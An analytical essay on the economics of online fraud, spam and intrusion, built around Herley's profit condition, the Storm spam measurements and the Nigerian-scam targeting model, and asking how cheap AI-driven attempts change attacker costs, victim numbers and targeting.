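# How cheap automated attempts change the economics of fraud and intrusion

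## How an attack makes or loses money

Online fraud means taking money from people by deceiving them over the phone or the internet, and intrusion means getting into an account or a computer system without permission. Both are carried out through attempts. An attempt is one try against one target, such as an email, a call, a login or an attack on a company's network. Automation made some attempts, such as bulk email, almost free long ago. AI systems are now cutting the cost of attempts that used to need a skilled person. The effect on the number of victims, and on the amount worth spending on defence, depends on the attacker's income and costs.

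Much of the research starts from a puzzle that Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Close to two billion people were using the internet while neglecting even basic security measures, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. Such neglect is still common. In 2025, only 31% of respondents to surveys in several countries always installed software updates, 22% consistently backed up their data and 53% regularly used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026). Herley's earlier paper, *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), argued that ignoring security advice is rational because the effort of following it far outweighs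 the harm from attacks. That may explain why people neglect security, but it doesn't explain why so few of them are harmed.

How many people attackers rob in a year depends on what one counts. Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025), in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, surveyed 9,397 US adults for the Pew Research Center. In the past year 32% had met at least one of six kinds of scam or attack, fraudulent card charges and undelivered goods included, and 21% had at some time lost money to one. For England and Wales the Office for National Statistics, in *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), estimated 4.2 million frauds against individuals in its survey for the year to March 2025. About 3 million of them involved a loss, and in 2.1 million of those the victim got all the money back. That leaves some 900,000 frauds that cost the victim something, fewer than two for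 every hundred people aged 16 and over. (Counting the reimbursed losses as well gives about six per hundred, which is closer to what matters to an attacker, who does not care whether the bank or its customer ends up paying.)

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's figure of 44% is much higher, but it counts lost data as well as lost money, and the announcement gives no time period for it. So "a small fraction" now looks too low on the broader measures, though most people still get through any one year unharmed. In the Pew survey, 68% of adults reported getting scam phone calls at least weekly. Someone who gets one such call a week gets 52 in a year, and nearly all of them must fail.

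Security engineers traditionally start from a threat model in which one defender faces one attacker who tries every available attack until something works, so any gap in the defence ends in a loss. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) points out that this model cannot hold for everyone at once. Even two million attackers would have a thousand users each to deal with, and nobody can try every attack on a thousand people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who uses the name of someone's dog to get into their bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who works in bulk faces the combined effort of all the defenders, not just the weakest one, and has to make money on average.

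### The profit condition

In Herley's account a criminal who wants to live off attacks has to do three things: choose a target, succeed against it, and monetise the result, which means turning the access, the data or the victim's trust into money the attacker can keep. The whole business is sustainable only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attempt and C the average cost. The average runs over every attempt, failures included. C takes in everything the attacker spends, from finding people worth attacking to cashing out.

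Both points matter for ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, so each ransom has to cover the cost of more than three successful break-ins on average, as well as the cost of all the failed attempts.

### What a success costs

People who call an attack "cheap" usually lump several costs together. The set-up cost covers things like software, address lists and rented servers, and the attacker pays it once, before the first attempt. The cost per attempt is the cost of each additional attempt after that. The monetisation cost, such as the cut taken by people who pass stolen money along, arises only when an attempt works. The cost per success is the total of all this spending divided by the number of attempts that bring in money.

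Write F for the set-up cost, N for the number of attempts, s for the share of attempts that pay, c for the cost per attempt and m for the monetisation cost of each success. Then

cost per success = F/(s × N) + c/s + m

and the attack makes money if the average take from a paying victim is larger than that. This is Herley's condition again, divided through by s. His C is broader than c: it spreads the set-up and monetisation costs over all the attempts too.

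A hypothetical fraud involves 100,000 attempts, of which one in a thousand succeeds. Set-up costs $5,000, and turning each success into money costs $240. The cost per attempt then falls a hundredfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.0001 |
| Set-up cost, per success | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Cost of 1,000 attempts, per success | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Monetisation cost, per success | $240.00 | $240.00 |
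| **Cost per success** | **$300.00** | **$290.10** |

Although an attempt now costs 99% less, a success costs only about 3% less. If a paying victim yields $400, the attacker's profit on each one rises only from $100 to roughly $110.

The lower cost does greatly change which further attempts are worth making. With $160 left from each victim after monetisation, one more attempt at the old price pays for itself if it has a one in 16,000 chance of working. At the new price, one in 1.6 million is enough. A fall in the cost per attempt may therefore change the number of attempts, and who receives them, long before it changes profits. But Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are hard to miss, so they alert defenders and attract competitors, both of which lower s.

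### The attacks that automation made cheap

Automation has changed different terms of that sum in different kinds of attack. Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, mostly email, that advertises something or opens a fraud. Once the sending system exists, another million messages cost little to send. A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recording or uses a synthetic voice. Robocalling has made it cheap to reach people in bulk by telephone, roughly as spam did by email.

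In credential stuffing, attackers use software to try passwords leaked from one site on other sites. It depends on people reusing passwords, as 66% of respondents did in the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *Survey shows that most Slovak residents ignore cybersecurity threats* (2025). Phishing tricks people into handing over passwords or payment details, often on a fake page. A phishing kit is ready-made software for running such pages. Its makers sell or rent it to other criminals, and it lowers the set-up cost more than the cost per attempt.

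These are scalable attacks in Herley's sense, because doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each target. Herley thought in 2014 that most kinds of attack were targeted, including phishing emails based on research into a single recipient.

An AI agent, meaning an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools and little human direction, doesn't fit neatly into this division. It can put separate effort into each target, and the total cost still grows with the number of targets, but the attacker pays for computing instead of a skilled person's wages. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, measured this cost in simulation in October 2025. They ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 (since superseded) once against each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move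 money on a blockchain. An attempt cost $1.22 on average. Two attempts succeeded, so the cost per success was $1,738, against average revenue of $1,847, for an average profit of $109 per success.

Here almost all of the cost per success comes from failed attempts. A hundredfold fall in the cost per attempt would bring it down to about $17, the opposite of what happens in the invented fraud above. The calculation leaves out the researchers' work in building the agent and whatever a thief would have paid to cash out, so the true margin might well have been negative. Whether cheap attempts transform a criminal trade depends on how much of the cost per success came from the attempts.

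### Why the cost is never zero

Herley concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort", though people often treat the costs of cybercrime as too small to matter. He argues that if an attack really cost nothing, attackers would aim it at every target continuously and use up every profitable opportunity immediately. Spam would crowd out all other traffic, so what needs explaining is why there is so little of it. He adds that a program that finds dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow, and someone has to pay for the infrastructure in the meantime. Making money from the victims is harder still.

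The spam argument shows that some cost exists, but not which cost holds attackers back. Herley's C includes every kind of cost, even fear of arrest, hours of tedious work and a shortage of helpers to move the money, so the claim that cost limits attacks is nearly true by definition. One could refute it only if someone named the specific cost that limits attacks.

In Allodi and Massacci's model, the large fixed cost of developing a working attack makes mass attackers put off developing new ones. The model predicts that these attackers will mostly use one weakness per version of a program, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. A large set of recorded attacks supported these predictions. Under this model, cheaper attempts would mostly lead to more of the same attacks, because the set-up cost would still discourage new ones.

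AI could weaken this limit by making new methods cheap to develop. The evidence so far is mixed. In Verizon's data, which run to November 2025, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example, so attackers were mainly using AI to produce more of what already existed. But exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches. Faster attackers could explain this, but so could slower repair, since organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

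Crime surveys give another reason not to infer harm from the price of an attempt alone. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse against individuals, which covers hacking and viruses, in the year to June 2026, 23% more than a year before but 54% fewer than in the year to March 2017. Fraud rose by 34% over the same roughly nine-year period. Hacking attempts seem unlikely to have become more expensive in that time. Better defences may have lowered their success rate, or criminals may have found fraud easier to monetise, but the survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

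### Where the condition stops binding

The condition would place no limit on an attacker if the cost were zero or the expected gain were infinite. Neither ever happens, but the condition can become very loose. Attackers who use hijacked computers pay no rent for them, but still bear a small cost because they give up the chance to sell them. Herley reports a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries.

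Rare, very large gains are a bigger difficulty. In a separate test on contracts that real thieves had already robbed, the agents of Xiao and colleagues exploited 19 of the more recent ones, and two of these accounted for 92% of the money from the 19. When gains are that uneven, an attacker can lose on nearly every attempt for a long time and still come out ahead, and a defender who watches those losses might wrongly conclude that the attack does not pay. Attackers can make the opposite mistake. The condition determines which attacks can last as a business, but newcomers who expect too much may keep a losing attack going for quite a while, particularly if attempts are cheap.

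The profit condition also applies only loosely to attackers who are not after money. Wired journalist Mat Honan's attackers spent several hours taking over his accounts and wiping his devices, but he suffered no direct financial loss, so the attack was a failure by that condition. Spies and saboteurs have budgets, but they weigh the cost against the value of a secret or a disruption, which outsiders cannot easily price.

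How much this matters varies by sector. Verizon found a financial motive in 99% of healthcare breaches and 98% of those in finance and insurance, while espionage figured in 15% of breaches in manufacturing and 21% in education. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported from the previous edition of Verizon's report that 87% of the attackers on manufacturers were after money and that 20% of the breaches involved espionage. These shares total more than 100%, so some intruders presumably wanted both.

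An attacker who doesn't want money has no monetisation cost. In the invented fraud, this removes $240 of the $300 cost per success. Making each attempt a hundred times cheaper then cuts the remaining cost from $60 to $50.10, a saving of 17%, compared with 3% for the thief. Cheaper attempts may therefore help a saboteur more than a thief. The difficulty of turning access into money protects many careless people from thieves, but not from someone who only wants to do damage.

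## Cost per attempt and cost per success: spam

Criminals don't publish accounts, so outsiders usually have to guess the terms of the profit condition. Spam is the best-measured exception. In 2008, a group of computer scientists followed a criminal operation's emails from sending to sale. Their figures suggest that an attempt can be unprofitable even if it costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

### From 350 million emails to 28 sales

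In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control). Storm's operators sent their orders through infected machines used as relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam orders passing through, so that anyone who clicked arrived at the researchers' website instead of the spammers'. The site copied the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising, but showed an error page when a visitor tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though some visitors might not have completed the payment. They argued that they did no extra harm, because Storm would have sent the same people the same emails anyway.

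The researchers also had to distinguish human visitors from programs that security firms run to follow links in spam. These programs made about 87% of the requests to the pharmacy site, not counting requests for images, and the researchers excluded those requests from the results.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. The last column of the table uses a retail price of $80 per million spam emails sent, slightly above the figure Kanich and colleagues took from anecdotal reports.

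| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Sending cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | | $0.00008 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 1 in 4 | $0.0003 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 | $2.64 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 376 | $993 |

Most of the loss came between the mail server and the visit, because of both spam filters and uninterested readers. The researchers could not separate the two effects for the whole campaign, but they sent Storm's spam to their own test accounts. Gmail let about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reach the inbox, Yahoo about 2 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at their university let through about 130. If every mail provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to produce a visit, which is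 hard to believe. Many of Storm's customers probably had weaker filters or went through their junk folders. The researchers found many smaller mail domains with no effective filtering.

### Who could profit

The 28 sales came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Online pharmacies of this kind paid a commission to whoever brought in the customer, so the spammer would have kept only part of this. At a 50% commission, the spammer's income falls to $3.93 per million emails. Anyone who hired a sender at $80 per million would have spent $993 on each sale and earned about $49 from it. Kanich and colleagues point out that sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to be worth buying.

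The gap is too wide to be due to chance in a small number of sales. The same underlying rate could easily have produced 19 sales or 40, but 40 would still have meant revenue of only about $11 per million emails. Even if $80 bought a million emails that mail servers actually accepted, the commission on them would have been about $16.50, roughly a fifth of the price.

Yet Storm went on advertising the pharmacy. The researchers' explanation is that the spammers owned the botnet. Storm also sent emails that tried to infect more computers, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. The pharmacy spam went to addresses spread across mail providers in almost the same way. An owner's main cost is labour, which Kanich and colleagues guessed at the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have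 brought in around $7,000 a day. If it had earned as much every day as it did on its active days, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, half of it for the spammers. A security specialist at IBM had been widely quoted as putting Storm's income at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

This still leaves a puzzle. Nobody who could rent out all of Storm's capacity for $80 per million would use it to earn $4. Presumably there were few buyers at $80, and the researchers likewise concluded that the retail market was too small to produce competitive prices. An advertised price for a criminal service can therefore be a poor guide to what an attempt costs the people who make most of the attempts. (Infecting computers in order to sell them would have paid worse still. Storm gained one new machine for every 178,000 emails in its better campaign, so at the prices Herley reports,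 a million emails would have yielded about a dollar's worth of machines at most.)

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

### What spammers earned and what spam cost

Three years later, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated the sales of whole businesses in *Show Me the Money* (2011). Online shops tend to number their orders in sequence, so someone who buys twice from a shop can subtract one order number from the other to learn how many orders came in between. In early 2011 the researchers placed 156 orders with ten businesses that advertised through spam, seven of them pharmacies and three sellers of counterfeit software. Together, the pharmacies were taking more than 82,000 orders a month and the software sellers more than 37,000. After allowing for the popularity of different products, the researchers estimated monthly revenue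 at $200,000 to $2.4 million per business, with a total of nearly $120 million a year for the ten.

These figures are rough because they include orders that banks later declined, and because some customers came through manipulated search results instead of email. Unusually, they could be checked, because the payment records of one of the pharmacies, Rx-Promotion, had become public. It had taken $609,000 in 27 days. Divided by the number of orders the researchers had estimated, that is about $58 per order, close to their estimate of $57. After refunds, commissions and the fees of payment processors (which were also a weak point of the trade), about 44% of the revenue was left to cover the drugs, overheads and any profit.

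In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised had worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year, and that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times as much. Spam is a standard example of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A spammer deciding whether to send another million emails weighs the $8 they might bring in against the cost of sending them, but ignores the time people will spend deleting them and the filters that mail companies have to run. At a ratio of a hundred to one, those emails would cost other people nearly $800.

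Reiley and Rao's working paper (2012), an earlier version of the work, gave the ratio as $100 lost for every $1 of profit, three times the figure for car theft and at least a hundred times that for car pollution. The harm per dollar of profit may well be higher than $100, because profit is smaller than revenue and the $20 billion covers only the United States while the $200 million is worldwide. But the ratio is an average. Putting one spammer out of business would save much less than a hundred times that spammer's income, because mail companies would still need their filters for all the others.

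Some people want what spam advertises. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat commercial spam that deceives nobody as advertising for which there is real demand. The shopping carts that Kanich and colleagues examined for their 2011 paper partly support this. Sexual-health products made up 62% of the items, but customers also picked antibiotics, antidepressants and asthma drugs. Americans chose such everyday medicines far more often than Canadians or Western Europeans did, perhaps because some of them had poor health insurance or none. Still, buyers would have to value their purchases at around a hundred times what they paid for their benefits to offset the cost of spam.

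### Why spam stayed limited

A botnet owner can send another million emails at very little cost and may earn a few dollars from them. Herley argues that some cost must still limit spam but doesn't identify which one. The Storm measurements give a better idea of what it is.

Filters lower the spammer's success rate. A filter that stops 99 out of every 100 emails that used to get through raises the sending cost of each sale a hundredfold, just as charging a hundred times as much for sending would. Spammers can compensate by sending a hundred times as many emails, and to some extent they did. Kanich and colleagues noted in 2008 that filters had pushed spammers to send more, and cited an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of spam sent even as less of it reaches anyone.

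But sending spam in volume draws attention to the machines that send it. Many mail companies use shared blacklists of computers that have sent spam, and 81% of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Most of these were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. Once a machine was listed, fewer of its emails got through at most mail domains. The main drawback of sending another million emails was therefore that the machines sending them became less useful to Storm's owners.

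A very large botnet also gives people fighting spam a single target. Rustock once sent an estimated 40% of the world's spam, according to EmailCloud's *The Economics of Spam*, an unsigned web history. When a Microsoft-led operation shut it down in March 2011, worldwide spam volume fell by a third overnight.

Spammers were also competing for the same buyers. Storm aimed its 348 million pharmacy emails at only 214 million different addresses, so more than a third of them were repeats. Over 20 pharmacy businesses were advertising through spam by 2010, and two whose bestsellers the researchers could compare had almost the same top ten. A second advertisement for the same pills is less likely to make a sale than the first, and any sale it does make may be taken from a competitor. It's hard to say how much this mattered, but there was still demand after years of heavy spamming. The ten businesses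 in the 2011 study were still receiving well over 100,000 orders a month.

### Spam in the age of AI

Spam's share of email fell from around 85% in 2009 to roughly 45% in recent years, according to EmailCloud, though any such figure depends on whether it includes emails that servers refuse outright.

Mail companies have also made it harder to send in bulk without being identifiable. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to keep spam complaints low and to authenticate their email, which means proving that it comes from the domain it claims. Google applies the rules to anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Unlike proposals to charge senders for each email, the rules add no fee per message, and a spammer can register and authenticate a domain like anyone else. But complaints then build up against that domain, and once filters block it, the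 spammer needs a new one. The spammer has to pay part of the set-up cost again each time and recover it from fewer emails.

AI has made spam cheaper to write. By April 2025, AI was generating 51% of spam, according to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a study by the email security company Barracuda with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone like a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Detection software can mistake human writing for AI writing, so the researchers first measured its false alarm rate on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost all of which people must have written. They studied only emails that Barracuda had caught, so AI's true share is higher if AI-written spam is better at getting past filters.

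Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to get rid of typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. Better prose doesn't necessarily produce more victims. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent mock phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a university. Of those who received a generic email written by AI, 3.7% clicked on the link, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Emails that AI had personalised did much better, at 10.0%.)

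This compares only how persuasive the emails were, because the researchers had arranged for the university's spam filter to let them all through. When they tested their emails against the filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949, but a few thousand emails from a new sender give a filter far less evidence than Storm's millions did. Czybik and colleagues add that once defenders knew about the campaign, they could have blocked it using the sender names alone. Defenders also use AI. For example, Cloudflare, which runs an email filter, uses language models to find the kinds of phishing that its filter misses before users report them.

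Eliminating the cost of writing would hardly have changed the economics of spam like Storm's, because one text served for hundreds of millions of emails and writing it was only a tiny part of the cost per sale. Having AI research each recipient and write each email separately cost Czybik and colleagues about 3 cents per email, or $30,000 per million. That is nearly 4,000 times what a million of Storm's pharmacy emails brought in. At that cost, emails can be profitable only if far more people respond or each success is worth much more than a $100 order of pills.

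## How the cost of an attempt decides who is attacked

An attacker who pays for every attempt has to decide which people are worth attacking. Herley modelled this decision in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). The paper is best known for its answer to the question in its title, but the model applies to any attack in which failures cost something and the attacker can only guess in advance who will yield money.

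### The model

In a population of N people, M are viable targets, meaning that they would yield money if attacked. The victim density d is M/N. An attacker nets G from attacking a viable person and loses C from attacking anyone else. Even a rich person is not viable if criminals can steal their banking password but cannot move the money out irreversibly.

An attacker who simply attacks everyone gets a return of N × (dG − (1 − d)C), which is positive if

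d > C/(G + C)

If one person in a hundred is a viable target, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs for the attacks to be profitable. A failed spam message costs close to nothing, and if failures cost nothing, the attacks are profitable as long as anyone is viable.

Attackers can usually do better than this, because some people look more promising than others. Herley reduces everything an attacker can observe about a person, such as their job or where they live, to a single score. Viable people tend to have higher scores, but the two groups overlap. The attacker picks a threshold and attacks everyone above it. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people above the threshold, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people above it. The return becomes

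N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting tp against fp for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, which rises steeply at first, as the attacker adds the most promising targets, and then flattens.

It pays to keep lowering the threshold as long as the extra gain from viable people, dG times the rise in tp, exceeds the extra loss on the others, (1 − d)C times the rise in fp. Profit is highest where the two are equal, which is where the slope of the curve is

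((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

This means attacking everyone whose chance of being viable, given their score, is above C/(G + C). The attacker goes after fewer people as the required slope gets steeper, which happens when attempts become more expensive, the gain falls, or viable people become rarer.

### A worked example

Take a million people, of whom 1,000 are viable, and a gain of $1,000. In both groups the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-viable people and on 1.81 for viable ones. If one picks a viable and a non-viable person at random, the viable one has the higher score 90% of the time. This is the least accurate of the three attackers in Herley's charts. (One caption in the paper puts the separation at 1.18, evidently a misprint, since that would give only 80%.)

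The best threshold for a separation μ is μ/2 + ln(slope)/μ. If an attempt costs $20, the slope is 999 × 20/1,000, or about 20, and the threshold is 2.56. 0.5% of non-viable people score that high, compared with 23% of viable people.

| Cost per attempt | Lowest chance worth an attempt | People attacked | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 51 | 5,500 | 227 | $122,000 |
| $2 | 1 in 501 | 99,600 | 699 | $502,000 |
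| $0.20 | 1 in 5,001 | 494,000 | 964 | $865,000 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt a hundredfold, from $20 to $0.20, multiplies the number of people attacked by about 90 but the number of victims by only about four. The number of victims cannot rise even fivefold, because at $20 the attacker already catches 227 of the 1,000 viable people. The number of people attacked can rise much further, because at $20 the attacker leaves nearly all of the 999,000 non-viable people alone. The people added are also worse prospects. Lowering the cost from $20 to $2 brings one more victim for every 200 extra people attacked, while lowering it from $2 to $0.20 brings one for every 1,500, which is worse than picking people at random.

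At $0.20 an attempt, attacking the whole population would make money too, about $800,000, but the attacker earns about $65,000 more by ignoring the less promising half.

### Protection by rarity

If only 100 of the million people are viable, the number of victims at $20 per attempt falls from 227 to 2, roughly a hundredfold drop for a tenfold fall in density. The attacker has fewer viable people to find and, having to be choosier, misses a larger share of them. Herley notes that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims a thousandfold, but this is true only for attacks that were barely worth anything to begin with. In the paper's example, the attacker would go from about four victims among 200 million people to none.

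At $0.20 per attempt, the same fall in density reduces the number of victims from 964 to 70, which is not much more than a proportional drop. Cheap attempts therefore remove most of the extra protection that people get from being rare.

The cost of an attempt may help explain why so many careless people escape harm. Herley imagines a population in which each person is vulnerable to only one of 10,000 different attacks. If the gain is 20 times the cost of an attempt, the most profitable strategy would be to rob fewer than 1% of them. If the cost per attempt then fell a hundredfold, it would be to rob about half. Someone would still have to develop the 10,000 attacks, however, and the model leaves out that cost.

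Cheap attempts also let an attacker survive a longer run of failures. An attacker who starts with $10,000, pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. For this reason, Herley expects real attackers to be much more cautious than the formula suggests. At $0.20 per attempt, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is almost zero.

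### Better screening

AI can make attempts cheaper, and it may also help attackers tell which targets are viable. If the separation in the example rises to 2.32, an attacker comparing a random viable target with a random non-viable one ranks the viable target higher 95% of the time.

| Cost per attempt | People attacked, 90% accuracy | People attacked, 95% accuracy | Victims, 90% accuracy | Victims, 95% accuracy |
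|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5,500 | 7,600 | 227 | 448 |
| $2 | 99,600 | 73,100 | 699 | 806 |
| $0.20 | 494,000 | 321,000 | 964 | 968 |

When attempts are cheap, better screening leads the attacker to target fewer people, because the attacker was already reaching most viable people and uses the better scores mainly to drop the others. At $20 per attempt, better screening leads the attacker to target more people, because more now meet the threshold of a 1 in 51 chance, and almost twice as many lose money. The number of victims rises in every row. An attacker who goes from $20 and 90% to $0.20 and 95% attacks about 59 times as many people and finds about four times as many victims. In this example, the lower cost affects who receives attempts much more than the better screening does.

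The evidence that machines can do this kind of sorting is indirect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2018 tool by Seymour and Tully that picked out valuable and susceptible social media users and wrote messages to suit them. It achieved click rates of 30% to 66%, but these reflect both the choice of targets and the tailoring of messages. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI researched the targets. Evaluators judged 88% of the resulting profiles useful and accurate, but accurate facts about someone are far from enough to tell whether they would pay.

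Herley also notes that an attacker needs examples, perhaps hundreds, to learn what viable people look like. If viable people are rare, only an attacker who is already good at recognising them can find that many at a profit. Cheap attempts ease this problem. The attacker who pays $0.20 finds 964 victims in one pass, and should then have a much better idea of whom to try next.

AI may also change who is viable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates growth in the number of attacks from "target uplift", the extent to which AI lets attackers of small victims take on larger and possibly better-defended ones. In the model this means a higher d or G, on top of any fall in C. If more skilful attacks doubled the number of viable people in the example to 2,000, the attacker paying $0.20 would find 1,970 victims instead of 964. At that cost per attempt,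 the number of victims depends almost entirely on how many people are viable.

### Why scammers mention Nigeria

Advance-fee fraud promises the victim a fortune in return for a smaller payment up front. In the best-known form, an email asks for help moving millions out of Nigeria. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website gave Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34% named another West African country. By then the story was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed the country's name. Scammers who invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could easily name a different country.

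Herley's explanation is that the opening email costs almost nothing to send, while every reply starts a long correspondence conducted by hand. The correspondence is therefore the attempt in the model, and the wording of the email serves as the score, because it determines who reaches that stage. The scammer loses the most on people who reply, take up days of his time and then back out. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start. A more believable one would bring in more replies and more people who eventually pay, but less profit.

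Suppose a scammer gains $1,000 from each victim. A million absurd emails draw 100 replies and yield 20 victims, while a million plausible emails draw 5,000 replies and yield 60 victims. If each failed correspondence costs $20 in labour, the absurd story earns $18,400 and the plausible one loses $38,800. If it costs $0.20, the absurd story earns almost $20,000 and the plausible one about $59,000. The plausible story earns more when a failed correspondence costs less than about $8.

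The weakest point of the argument is that Herley had no data on how often either kind of email succeeds, an objection made in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* The emails in the catalogue might come mostly from beginners who hardly ever succeed, while better scammers use other stories. Imitation could also explain the pattern. If the first successful scammers were Nigerian, their friends and relatives would have copied them, followed by people in neighbouring countries. A scammer in Nigeria can also more easily supply local documents, or accomplices to meet a victim who insists on visiting. Cognition and Culture suggests checking whether many scammers elsewhere only pretend to be in Nigeria, which would offer some support for Herley's account. The linguist Deborah Schaffer, who has studied these emails, told Dark Reading for *Will Generative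 AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?* that she "kind of" bought the theory, but that "a lot of the scammers are doing their best" and haven't mastered English.

Herley's argument can hold even if scammers never reasoned this way. If absurd emails made more money than plausible ones, scammers who copied them would stay in business, whatever their reasons for copying. But the argument still depends on absurd emails making more money, and counting how often they mention Nigeria cannot establish that.

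Jakobsson and Yen later tested part of Herley's argument in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015). They showed 107 people eight messages and asked them to pick the main risk in each. The two traditional Nigerian emails had the most correct answers. For four messages aimed at particular people, such as replies to their online advertisements, between 42% and 63% of answers were naive. So the traditional story puts most people off, as Herley assumed. The experiment could not show the other half of the argument, that those who remain are more likely to pay.

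Robinson and Edwards (2024), in *Fraudsters target the elderly*, tested whether scammers prefer some respondents to others. Software posing as four invented characters, plus a control program, answered real scam emails and had conversations with 296 scammers in total. Scammers sent an average of 5.5 replies to both a kind old woman and a polite business professional, 4.0 to the control, and 3.6 to a rude middle-aged man. This fits the idea that scammers put more work into people who seem viable targets, but the evidence is weak. Only the old woman's result was statistically significant, and with four comparisons, chance alone would produce one that strong roughly one time in ten.

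### Whether AI makes the absurd story unnecessary

If an absurd opening pays only because conversation is expensive, cheap automated conversation should make it unnecessary. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted something close to this in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that scams were limited by the labour of persuading people who had already replied. Language models would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and a subtler approach would work on many more people than a story about a generous king of Nigeria does. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, on the podcast Complex Systems, Manish Goregaokar said that people who felt safe because they could spot a Nigerian scam should stop relying on that.

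Scammers who use AI tell other stories. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, Schneier describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT until OpenAI disrupted the network. Its members posed as romantic partners, sellers of gold and cryptocurrency investments, gambling sites offering bonuses, and police officers collecting fines.

But the move to believable stories began before language models could have caused it. In 2015, Jakobsson and Yen thought that realistic scams were replacing the kind Herley had studied. Two Nigerian scammers interviewed for Mother Jones' *What I Learned Hanging Out With Nigerian Email Scammers* (2014) said they used to make up to $12,000 from a victim and now typically made about $200, because Americans had become "very wise". Only the ratio of C to G matters in the model, so a sixtyfold fall in the gain is as bad for a scammer as a sixtyfold rise in the cost of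 a conversation. A fall that large gives scammers a strong reason to look for a new story, even without AI.

Researchers also have trouble telling how much AI is involved. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams, could not distinguish messages written by AI from those written by people.

MacAndrew (2026) reports in *The Yahoo Boys* that the prince email "has not gone away", although the culture around it has expanded into romance fraud and sextortion. This is consistent with the prediction. In the hypothetical figures above, the absurd email earns slightly more when conversation gets cheaper, and since emails cost almost nothing to send, a scammer can send both kinds.

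The cost of a conversation may not fall to zero either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) predicts that software will take over the early stages of romance scams while people continue to extract the money at the end. Scammers would still have to screen their targets, but could do it later and more accurately. The opening message could be believable, the software could talk to everyone who answers, and only those who seemed close to paying would reach a human. The prediction looks sound as economics, but the available evidence cannot show how much of the change in scammers' stories is due to AI.

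### Wasting scammers' time

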